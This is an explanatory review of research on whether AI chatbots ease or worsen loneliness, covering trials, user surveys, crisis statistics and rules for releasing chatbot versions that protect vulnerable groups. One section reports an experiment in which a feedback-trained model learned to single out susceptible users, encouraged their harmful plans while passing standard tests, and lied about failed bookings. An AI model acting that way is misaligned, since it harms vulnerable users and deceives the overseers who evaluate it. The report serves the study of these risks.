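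Relief right after a conversation doesn't necessarily last. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a two-week trial by the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with 296 first-semester university students. Each day, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another talked to a supportive chatbot and a third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The chatbot did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness. Only the students who texted a fellow student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

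A much larger French trial found harm on average. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the trial, which was reported in a working paper from the research network CESifo. Researchers followed 12,365 adults for 28 days and asked half of them to have personal conversations with AI chatbots, while the rest carried on as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the others. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

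Osmonbekov doesn't give the size of these effects, and they could be small, since the trial was large enough to reliably detect an average effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations. The comparison group also had no daily task. Writing about personal problems every day might make people dwell on them even without a chatbot, and Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggested to Osmonbekov that AI conversations may prolong this kind of brooding. The trials that gave their comparison groups a journal or word games found no average harm from the chatbot. In the British trial, too, emotional conversations had slightly worse results than political ones.

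These findings can all be true. A chatbot may comfort someone for an evening and still leave them lonelier after a month if they stop having dinner with friends. Someone who already eats alone wouldn't lose that company, so a chatbot might harm them less than it harms a sociable person, or even help them. But if the main danger is dependence, lonely people should be at greater risk, because they have fewer other sources of comfort.

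The trials don't show which of these is right. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference by the strength of people's social networks, but they could easily have missed one. In their March version, Fang and colleagues reported that personal conversations reduced socialising among people who already socialised little. But their coefficient was negative, which would normally mean that socialising fell more among people who already socialised a lot, and it came from one of many such tests. People who started that trial very lonely tended to finish it less lonely, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain this.

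Older people who live alone may have little company for a chatbot to displace, but trials in older adults have so far been too imprecise to show whether chatbots reduce loneliness. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (2026) combined three randomised trials, some of which may have used robots, with 190 participants in total. The average effect was a fall in loneliness of 0.67 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23. Osmonbekov mentions a reported decline in loneliness among nearly 1,000 older adults who used a chatbot in a New York pilot programme. If the programme had no comparison group, regression to the mean could explain the decline.

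*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (2026), a review of the wider research, also concludes that studies have documented harms such as dependence in some groups of users but have not yet measured them as causal effects across the population.

The French trial is probably large enough to provide an answer, if its researchers measured loneliness at the start. The loneliest tenth would be about 1,240 participants, and a comparison among them alone could reliably detect an effect as small as about 0.16 standard deviations in either direction.

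## Surveys and records of existing users

Trials of chatbots and loneliness have mostly lasted a month or less, and most assigned people a chatbot they hadn't chosen. Surveys and company records can cover a year or more, the products people already use, and enough people to include rare events. But the people studied decide whether to use a chatbot, so it is hard to tell whether chatbot use causes loneliness or results from it.

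### Which comes first?

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 people answered all four surveys. In each survey, participants reported how emotionally isolated they had felt over the previous four months, and how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as companionship or advice on life decisions. The share who had used chatbots this way ranged from 26% to 30% across the surveys.

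Researchers can look for the order of events in such data with a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts people's answers in one survey from their own answers in the survey before. If L is loneliness and U is chatbot use, the model has two equations:

L(next) = a₁ + b₁L(now) + c₁U(now) + error

U(next) = a₂ + b₂U(now) + c₂L(now) + error

If c₁ is positive, then among people who are equally lonely now, those who use chatbots more tend to be lonelier at the next measurement. If c₂ is positive, lonelier people tend to use chatbots more later.

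This simple version still mixes lasting differences between people with changes within each person. A stricter version compares each person's answers in each survey with their own average across all the surveys. Someone who is always equally isolated and always uses a chatbot equally often does not affect the result, because neither score changes. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied the stricter version to 1,923 older Dutch adults. Social internet use predicted slightly less loneliness later, but loneliness did not predict later internet use.

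Folk and Dunn found that increased isolation predicted more social chatbot use four months later, and that increased use predicted more isolation four months after that. When they used a broader measure of how socially connected people felt, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains this pattern by saying that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a chatbot is less likely to change it. Measurement error could also produce the pattern, because Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question, which captures it only roughly. If a lonely person who often talks to a chatbot happens to answer cheerfully in March, they will probably report more isolation in July, and the chatbot will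 appear to be the cause. The broader measure is less vulnerable to this error, and it showed no significant effect of chatbot use.

Comparing people with themselves over time removes the influence of things that stay the same, such as personality, but not of things that change, such as health. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as moving home, breaking up or becoming a parent. None of these predicted more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the result. Depression that worsens over several months is harder to record. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. The effect of chatbots on severely lonely people is still unknown, according to the Association for Psychological Science's article.

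*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a similar study, found that students who felt more supported by chatbots were slightly less lonely at the next survey. But they were also more anxious about social interaction, which in turn predicted more loneliness. Feeling supported by a chatbot is different from using one, since people who use one and get nothing from it would score low on perceived support.

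### Motive and social network among Character.AI users

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. They measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. They measured social networks by asking how many friends and relatives each person could talk to about private matters.

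Companionship was the main reason for using the service for 11.8% of users, but 51.0% described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Users with smaller networks were somewhat more likely to choose companionship, by about 3 percentage points per standard deviation, and more willing to tell chatbots personal things. They did not use chatbots more intensely overall.

Zhang and colleagues identified companionship use in three ways, including from the chats that 237 users donated. They tested whether it went with lower wellbeing, and whether the association was stronger among more intense users (confidence intervals in brackets):

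| Measure of companionship use | Association with wellbeing | Change in the association as intensity rises |
|---|---|---|
| Stated main reason | -0.48 (-0.70 to -0.25) | -0.31 (-0.56 to -0.06) |
| Words used to describe the chatbot | -0.32 (-0.47 to -0.17) | +0.01 (-0.14 to +0.16) |
| Share of donated chats | -0.27 (-0.46 to -0.09) | -0.13 (-0.32 to +0.05) |

Companionship users had lower wellbeing on all three measures of companionship use. The interaction between companionship use and intensity of use is much less certain, because it was significant on only one measure, which depends on the roughly 130 people who chose companionship as their main reason for use. On the second measure, which classes over 570 people as companionship users, the confidence interval excludes an interaction as large as -0.31. Zhang and colleagues also tested two interactions with self-disclosure, the sharing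 of personal information. Correcting for all five tests would raise the p-value for the significant intensity result from 0.014 to 0.07.

Even if the interaction is real, intense companionship users had about the same wellbeing as light ones. In the same analysis, each standard deviation of intensity went with a 0.30 increase in wellbeing among people with other motives, but almost no change among companionship users (0.30 - 0.31 = -0.01). The gap between the two groups widened with intensity because wellbeing was higher among intense users with other motives.

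Only two of the seven items on the intensity scale concern how long people chat and how many chatbots they confide in. The others include whether people are proud to tell others about their chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. Happy people may be more willing to express pride, so the scale is a poor measure of how much people use chatbots.

Self-disclosure had a clearer pattern, though again only for people who chose companionship as their main reason for use. Their wellbeing was about 0.30 lower for each additional standard deviation of disclosure. This could easily be because unhappy people have more troubles to disclose. In the donated chats, 61% of high-disclosure conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts.

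### Did people with few friends fare worse?

Zhang and colleagues found no significant sign that the association between companionship use and wellbeing depended on the size of someone's social network, and they conclude that any such difference is too small to matter. However, the interval for the interaction runs from -0.14 to +0.28, and the association itself was only -0.22 in that analysis. Companionship use could therefore be associated with much lower wellbeing in people with small networks and no lower wellbeing in people with large ones.

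Network size interacted significantly with the intensity of all chatbot use (-0.11). Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefit of having friends. But someone could also cite the interaction as evidence that chatbots help isolated people. Intense use went with 0.25 higher wellbeing on average, so the interaction implies a difference of about 0.36 for people with small networks (one standard deviation below average) and 0.14 for people with large ones (one above).

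A single survey isn't enough to support the title of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in the Chinese city of Guangzhou, found the opposite. Older people who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human ties. Among the companionship users, though, those more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier. The two surveys' results could differ because of age, culture, the products, or who chose to use AI in each place.

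### The same users a year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. It concludes that sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing because people spent less time with others in person.

It is less clear whether heavier chatbot use came before lower wellbeing. Baseline use had no significant direct link to wellbeing a year later, after adjustment for baseline wellbeing and later chatbot use. The coefficient for intensity was -0.03 (p = 0.51), and those for companionship and self-disclosure were just as small. The only significant link was indirect. People who used chatbots more at baseline tended to use them more at follow-up, when heavier use was associated with lower wellbeing.

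Zhang and colleagues measured that later use in the same survey as wellbeing and time spent with other people. Their results would look much the same if people whose social lives had shrunk during the year became unhappy and turned to chatbots. To test whether the timing mattered, they replaced use at follow-up with simulated values partway between the two surveys. The association with wellbeing stayed negative but weakened as the simulated use moved closer to baseline. That would happen if unhappiness leads to chatbot use, but also if chatbots do harm that fades quickly.

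Dropout was 63%, mostly because people had left the website that Zhang and colleagues used to recruit them. People who had used chatbots intensely at baseline and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 among everyone at baseline and 4.41 among those who returned, but the difference doesn't mean that anyone became less satisfied, because those who returned were less happy to begin with. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for dropout, but it can't recover what happened to the heaviest users who left.

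Another 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI. The main analysis counts their chatbot use as zero, which would be wrong for anyone who had moved to a different chatbot. Leaving these people out gave similar results.

### Reddit posts before and after Replika

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied what people wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first posted in a forum about the companion chatbot Replika. They searched for users who wrote phrases such as "my Replika", and matched 1,984 of them with people who had posted about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, people who had posted about voice assistants, and people who hadn't posted about AI assistants. They matched people on how often they had posted, the words they used and earlier signs of poor mental health.

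Software then labelled posts that resembled those in forums about loneliness, depression or suicide. Yuan and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare the groups. The share of posts expressing loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points more among Replika users, depending on the comparison group. The share expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points more. Replika users also wrote more about other people.

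These increases are troubling, but the method has a serious weakness. The second year starts when someone first posts in a Replika forum, which may be months after they began using Replika. They may have joined the forum because they were going through a hard time. The forum also invites people to discuss loneliness, and all posts there fall in the second year. Unless the analysis excluded forum posts, posts expressing loneliness could become more common just because people had found a place to write about it.

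Matching can't remove the influence of events that Reddit posts don't reveal. Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots, one of whom had lost a partner and chose a celebrity character as a girlfriend because she was positive, as the partner had been. If a bereaved person writes more about grief and loneliness after starting to use a chatbot, the bereavement is at least as likely a cause as the chatbot. The interviewees described both comfort and withdrawal from other people, so the average change in language probably combines different experiences.

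### A small share of users accounts for most emotional use

Company records show what people do with a chatbot more reliably than surveys do. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to check over 3 million conversations, without any person reading them, for emotional signs such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling the user by a pet name.

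The researchers looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. For most signs, most of these users showed them rarely or never, for example in less than 1% of conversations. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. The researchers ranked users on each sign separately, so the top tenth may not always be the same people.

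Emotional use is probably even rarer among ChatGPT users in general. In an earlier sample, most signs of emotional use were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text, and heavy voice users showed them more often than other voice users. Any effect of emotional use would therefore be hard to see in an average over all users.

But a high share of emotional conversations is not itself a harm. Phang and colleagues also tracked changes in each person's use for up to three months. Most trends were flat or downward, but emotional signs became more common in a minority of users. Some of those increases will have been due to chance. Phang and colleagues note that they didn't know enough about users' lives to tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or events elsewhere caused the rest.

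### Conversations that show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week. At the time, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Number among 800 million |
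|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. The figures are from October 2025, and OpenAI warned that they could change significantly as its methods and users changed.

These estimates are also uncertain because the signs are so rare. Suppose that 500 in every million users (0.05%) really show signs of psychosis or mania. If software detects 80% of them, it flags 400 people correctly. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, that adds about 300 people. The company would report a rate of 0.07%, and 43% of the people counted would have been flagged by mistake. OpenAI makes the same point with the example of a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy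 people than sick ones.

A weekly rate doesn't determine how many people are affected over a year. The yearly figure would still be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, but 7.8% (52 × 0.15%) if they were different people each week.

Above all, these numbers don't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many people would have suicidal thoughts or psychotic symptoms even if they had never used a chatbot, and some of them will tell ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT could have made their condition worse, made it better or had no effect.

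### Harms too rare for a trial

Trials have a comparison group, which these records lack, but they have too few people. Suppose nobody developed psychosis in a four-week trial with 2,028 participants, the size of the British trial by Kirk and colleagues. If the true risk over four weeks is p, the chance of seeing no cases is:

(1 - p)²⁰²⁸

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.15%, so the trial could not rule out risks smaller than that. Dividing 3 by the number of participants gives the same answer (3 / 2,028 = 0.15%). Among a billion users, a risk of 0.15% would mean 1.5 million cases. A trial would need about 300,000 participants without a single case to rule out a risk above 1 in 100,000, and a risk of that size would still mean 10,000 cases among a billion users.

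Even that calculation assumes that researchers would hear about every case, but someone in the middle of a breakdown may well stop answering questionnaires. Phang and colleagues report that only 981 of the 2,539 people who joined the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues completed it.

In a large trial, some people would have a crisis for unrelated reasons, so researchers would also have to compare crisis rates with and without the chatbot. If a chatbot doubled the risk of a crisis from 0.1% to 0.2%, a trial would need about 47,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

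### What individual cases can establish

Most of what the public knows about severe harm comes from individual cases. The Australian Psychological Society, for example, mentions a family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager towards suicide. Chat records may show that a chatbot agreed with a delusion or discouraged someone from seeking help, and a company can correct this behaviour without knowing how common it is. A case is stronger evidence that the chatbot caused the harm if symptoms began after heavy use, eased when the person stopped and returned when they resumed, though many episodes of illness come and go anyway.

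Reported cases can't show how often such harm occurs or who is most at risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* mentions experts who think chatbots can reinforce harmful thoughts, particularly in people with a history of mental health problems. That is plausible, but people with such a history also have more crises without a chatbot. Suppose they make up 20% of users and 60 of 100 reported cases. Reported cases are then six times as common among them as among other users: (60 / 20) / (40 / 80) = 6. If they are also six times as likely to have a crisis without a chatbot, the reports are no evidence that chatbots multiply their risk by more than anyone else's.

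The death of a teenager is more likely to lead to news coverage or a lawsuit than a similar death at 50, so a collection of public cases could consist mostly of young people even if the risk were the same at every age. The lack of a recorded illness is also weak evidence that someone was healthy, since many conditions first appear in young adults and the person may never have seen a doctor.

Isolation and heavy chatbot use may be early symptoms of the illness. Mania brings extra energy and a reduced need for sleep, so the start of a manic episode might lead someone to talk to a chatbot all night. Someone developing psychosis may stop seeing friends weeks before anyone notices what is wrong. Researchers could partly separate cause from symptom by comparing people who had a first episode with similar people who didn't, using chat records from well before the first signs of illness.

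## Using effects on user groups to train and release assistants

Companies that train chatbots rely heavily on what people approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare pairs of replies, and the company trains a reward model to predict which one they will prefer. It then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) point out in *SharedRep-RLHF* that a single reward model for everyone favours the dominant groups. Companies also use A/B tests to choose between finished versions of a chatbot, giving each version to a random group of users and comparing the average results.

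Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot for a month. The warm version raises the wellbeing of 90% of users by 2 points and lowers that of the other 10% by 8, for an average gain of 1.0. The plain version raises everyone's wellbeing by 0.8. If the company chooses by the average, it will release the warm version. It would make the same choice as long as the harmed users lost less than 10 points each, the loss at which the two averages are equal (0.9 × 2 - 0.1 × 10 = 0.8).

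Choosing by user approval could be worse, because votes don't measure how much each person gains or loses. If all users vote for the version that is better for them, the warm version wins by 90 to 10. It would win by the same margin if the harmed users lost 80 points each and the average effect were -6.2. People may also vote too early, since Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of a friendly AI fades over a month.

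*Treatment Effect Risk* argues that online platforms are especially prone to this problem. Their changes often have small average effects, so a change could still harm many users. After testing a change, platforms usually either drop it or give it to everyone.

### What a model learned from thumbs-up ratings

Training can also produce a chatbot that treats a few users badly and everyone else well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but a susceptible minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in.

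Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background details. It encouraged their harmful plans but still gave everyone else appropriate advice. With this small share of susceptible users, its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity were no different from before training, probably because the test questions lacked the details that triggered the behaviour.

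Williams and colleagues tried two remedies for the harmful behaviour. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training material, did little to stop it but improved the model's test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In a travel-booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of booking.

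This experiment used models from 2024 and no real users, so it is not evidence of how current chatbots behave. Later trials with real people support one of its premises, that what people enjoy in a conversation can be a poor guide to what is good for them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the friendly AI was more engaging but did not improve wellbeing on average. That trial gave people models with fixed levels of warmth, so it didn't test whether a model trained on their ratings would learn to single out susceptible users.

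### Setting a floor for every group

The company could choose the version with the highest average effect among those that meet a minimum in every group it has named:

Maximise E[τ_v] subject to τ_v(g) ≥ f for every group g

Here τ_v(g) is the average effect of version v in group g, E[τ_v] is its average effect on everyone, and f is the floor. Suppose the floor is zero. If one of the named groups consists of exactly the harmed users, the warm version fails because its average effect in that group is -8, and the company releases the plain one. If the company names only men and women as groups, and the harm is equally common in both, the warm version passes. If the company defines a group with a questionnaire that selects 20% of users, including four-fifths of those harmed, the warm version's average effect in that group is -2.0. It fails a floor of zero but would pass a floor of -3.

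A floor on averages doesn't limit how many people lose within a group. In an example from Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, a drug helps 80% of one group and harms the other 20%, while in a second group it helps 60% and harms nobody. The average effect is 0.6 in both. Wu and colleagues therefore cap the fraction harmed. Their rule treats a group only if:

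Share helped > (1 + β) × share harmed

A stricter cap requires a larger β. With a β of 4, the drug would go only to the second group, because 80% is less than five times 20%.

Because a trial gives only a range for the fraction harmed, a cautious company would have to apply the cap to the upper limit. A 5% cap would then have blocked the college's AI tutor, whose upper limit was 30%. Wu and colleagues suggest narrowing the range by asking experts how closely the two potential outcomes are related.

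### Averaging over the worst-affected users

Instead of naming groups, the company could look at the average effect among the worst-affected share of users, α:

(1/α) × ∫₀^α Q(t) dt

Q(t) is the effect at position t when users are ranked from the largest loss to the largest gain. For the worst-affected tenth of users, the average effect is -8 with the warm version and +0.8 with the plain one. For the worst-affected half, the averages are 0 and +0.8. The warm version does better only if α, the share of users included in the average, is above about 83%, so the company can reject it without choosing α precisely.

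But nobody can rank users by their individual effects. *Treatment Effect Risk* proves that ranking them by the average effect for people like them gives an upper limit on the average effect among the worst-affected users, so the true figure is at least as bad. With the questionnaire, the worst-affected tenth would appear to lose 2 points each, when they actually lose 8.

The upper limit can still reveal a problem. In the French trial of job counselling, the estimated average effect of the switch was +1.2 percentage points (90% confidence interval -0.35 to +2.8). But among the 56% of jobseekers with the worst predicted effects, the average effect was negative at the 90% confidence level. When the analysis used only four characteristics, including age and living in the Paris region, it found no significant harm.

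*Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (Fan, Qi and Xu, 2025) applies the same formula to people's final outcomes instead of the effects on them. This protects the people who end up worst off, who may not be the people harmed. Suppose most users would score 50 for wellbeing without a chatbot, and the tenth of users harmed by the warm version would score 70. With the warm version, most users score 52 and the harmed users score 62, so the worst-off tenth score 52. The worst-off tenth score 50.8 with the plain version, so the rule selects the warm one. If the harmed users would instead have scored 40 without a chatbot, the worst-off tenth score 32 with the warm version and 40.8 with the plain version, so the rule selects the plain one.

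Fan and colleagues used data from an American job-training experiment and found that rules designed for the average person, or for the bottom 80%, could cause substantial losses among the bottom 25%. The right rule depends on whether the company cares more about not making people worse off or about helping people who are already badly off.

### Putting the worst group first

A stricter rule ignores every group except the one that does worst:

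Choose the version v with the highest min over g of τ_v(g)

If the groups are the harmed users and everyone else, the lowest group effect is -8 for the warm version and +0.8 for the plain one, so the worst-group rule picks the plain version. The rule can also reject a version that helps most users far more. If a third version gave 90% of users +5 and the rest +0.7, its average would be +4.57, but the rule would still pick the plain version because +0.8 is more than +0.7. A rule that picks the highest average among versions with no group effect below zero would choose the third version.

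### Giving users different versions

The company could give each person the version with the highest estimated effect for people like them, using estimates from a causal forest, for example. If it could perfectly identify the users whom the warm version harms, it would give them the plain version and everyone else the warm one. The average effect would then be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = +1.88, well above the average for either version alone.

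The questionnaire selects 20% of users, who get the plain version (+0.8). The other 80% get the warm version (+1.75 on average), so the overall average is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1.75 = +1.56. The warm version still harms 2% of all users because the questionnaire misses them, and another 12% get the plain version when the warm one would have been better for them.

Economists and statisticians have studied such rules for two decades. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017) credits Charles Manski with starting the econometric work in 2004, and says that Kitagawa and Tetenov later restricted the search to a set of permitted rules, such as simple ones. They judge a learned rule by its regret, the gap between its average result and that of the best permitted rule. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) explains that the upper limit on regret is roughly proportional to √(v/n), where v measures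 the complexity of the permitted rules and n is the number of people in the data. A set of rules four times as complex needs about four times as many people to keep the same limit. This is a reason to prefer a rule based on a short questionnaire to one with dozens of inputs.

### Training on the spread of preferences

These rules choose between finished versions, but researchers have also changed the training itself. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys methods that treat disagreement between people as part of the target, rather than as noise to average away. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) lists three aims: a model may present a range of views, adopt a particular view on request, or give different answers as often as people hold them. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) writes the last aim as:

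P_model(y | x) ≈ P_population(y | x)

For a question x, the model gives answer y about as often as the population would.

Users benefit from variety in a chatbot's behaviour only if they get the behaviour that suits them, so matching the spread of opinion doesn't by itself protect anyone. Suppose the chatbot is warm in a random 90% of conversations because 90% of users prefer that, and effects are proportional to the share of warm conversations. The users whom warmth harms still get it in 90% of their conversations and lose 7.1 points each (0.9 × -8 + 0.1 × 0.8). The average effect across all users is +0.98, slightly below that of the warm version alone.

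Some methods therefore train separate reward models for different groups. One, called MaxMin-RLHF, trains the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group has the lowest. Mukherjee and colleagues tested it on film reviews in a population where the majority preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred short ones. The minority's results came close to the majority's only once the minority made up about 20% of the population. Below that, the minority's reward model had too little data, so the method trained the chatbot on a poor estimate of what the minority wanted.

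Their solution is to learn what the groups have in common from everyone's data, and to use each group's own data only to learn how it differs. Across tasks including mathematics and dialogue, this raised the win rate (the share of comparisons in which a method's reply was judged better) by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a similar approach for individuals. Few users give enough ratings to train their own model, so researchers describe each person's preferences as a mixture of a few shared patterns.

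*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for users who belong to several groups at once. Ten overlapping groups can form up to 1,024 combinations, too many to train a policy for each. The method learns from one comparison per user and gives a guarantee on distortion for every named group simultaneously. Distortion is the welfare a group would get from the best single policy for that group, divided by the welfare it actually gets, so a value of 1 means the group has lost nothing.

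In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the new method's distortion for the worst group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for an older method that ignores groups. This means the best single policy would have given that group 8% more welfare than the new method did, and 28% more than the older one.

The guarantee is weaker when people choose very consistently. In the worst case, with unlimited data, distortion can be as high as:

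(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β - 1)

This β measures how reliably people choose the option they like better. The limit is 1.08 when β is 1 and 5.0 when β is 10. People who sometimes waver between options they like about equally show that their preference is weak, but if they always choose their favourite, a slight preference looks the same as a strong one, as in the vote that the warm chatbot won by 90 to 10.

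All of these results concern preferences. A user who becomes dependent on a warm chatbot may strongly prefer it, and a method that perfectly served every group's preferences would then give the most vulnerable group more of what harms it. To prevent this, a company would have to measure an outcome such as loneliness a month later instead of approval, and that data is much harder to collect.

### Noise, privacy and fairness

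Rules that protect the worst-affected group can reject a version because of chance. Suppose the company tests the plain version in 20 groups, the true effect is +0.8 points in each, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. There is a 99% chance that at least one group will appear to lose, so a rule requiring every estimate to be at least zero would almost always reject a version that helps every group. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in simulations. No rule for deciding whom to treat could reliably keep the harm rate below 10%, and the best rule had a harm rate of about 40% even where effects differed strongly between people.

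This is a good argument against testing many small groups, but not against protecting groups at all. With four groups, each five times as large, the chance of a false alarm falls to 14%. Before it acts, the company can also repeat the test on new users from the group with the lowest result.

Privacy is a harder problem, because finding vulnerable users may require information about their loneliness or mental health. How much is needed depends on the rule. If a company will release one version to everyone, it can limit collection to volunteers in a trial. If it gives people different versions, it has to classify every user. The method by Brodkey and colleagues also requires information about each user's groups after release. The results of Williams and colleagues point to another risk, which is that a chatbot can use the details that help it protect susceptible users to exploit them instead.

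Different treatment can also be paternalistic or discriminatory. In the example, 60% of the people selected by the questionnaire would do better with the version they don't get. If they are mostly old or disabled, they may reasonably feel that the company has given them a worse product because of who they are. *Treatment Effect Risk* notes that ethical and reputational concerns are among the reasons companies generally can't personalise on everything they know.

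Treating everyone alike doesn't settle which version to release, though, because the warm version leaves a tenth of users 8 points worse off and the others 2 points better off. The company could release the plain version to everyone, which would lower the average by 0.2 points, or recommend a version to each user and let them change it. Letting people choose respects their judgement but protects them less, since those who are becoming dependent may be the least willing to switch.

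### Outcomes that arrive after training

Companies receive thumbs-up ratings within seconds, but a loss of friends or skill may take a year to appear, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Anthropic, for example, published results for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and for Mythos 5.1 in September. Training on outcomes that appear much later is also technically difficult. When Williams and colleagues tried to train their model over conversations of up to ten steps, the training became unstable.

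A company can use evidence that takes a long time to gather without training on it directly. It could randomly assign some willing users to a less warm version for several months, measure how they fare, and use the result to set limits for later models. The result may still apply to later models if it concerns a trait they share. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues is therefore more useful here than a comparison of two products, because it varied warmth within a single model. Companies could also look for early signs that predict later harm, but they would have to check that changing the sign also changes the outcome.

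### What developers measure and change

Developers already treat some users differently, most clearly by age. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to follow stricter rules for users known or predicted to be under 18. The model should not engage in romantic roleplay with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. ChatGPT also encourages teenagers to take breaks during long sessions and gives parents tools to manage their children's use.

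OpenAI tested Astra on difficult cases in six areas, including emotional reliance, self-harm and eating disorders. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, in all six. OpenAI warns that the scores don't estimate how often problems occur in ordinary use, because it chose the cases for their difficulty. OpenAI also tests whether models refuse harmless requests or add judgemental warnings, and reports that Astra is less likely to do so. Running that test separately for users it treats as vulnerable would help answer the charge of paternalism.

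For adults, OpenAI focuses on signs of distress within conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI said that an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. The Decoder reported that the share of replies following OpenAI's rules rose from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence and from 77% to 91% for suicide. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also tested a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, since a single message may not show that someone is in danger.

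Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes tests that use invented messages about suicide and self-harm, some clearly dangerous, some harmless and some ambiguous. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to users who discussed these subjects. Changing its chatbot's standing instructions largely solved the problem, and the company said it was working on a fix in training. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported mixed results on its standard safety tests and again found that the standing instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

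These results are scores for the models' replies, mostly grouped by topic. OpenAI's scores for under-18s come closest to results by user group, but they measure whether replies follow the rules for teenagers, not whether teenagers become less lonely or more dependent. A chatbot could reply perfectly to every message about self-harm and still leave some users with fewer friends after a year.

To publish effects by user group, a company would need a randomised comparison, baseline measurements and enough people in each group. Naming the groups before release would also help. Lobentanzer recommends that organisations planning to adopt AI systems specify which users and tasks they expect to benefit, and later measure the results in the same units as the forecast.
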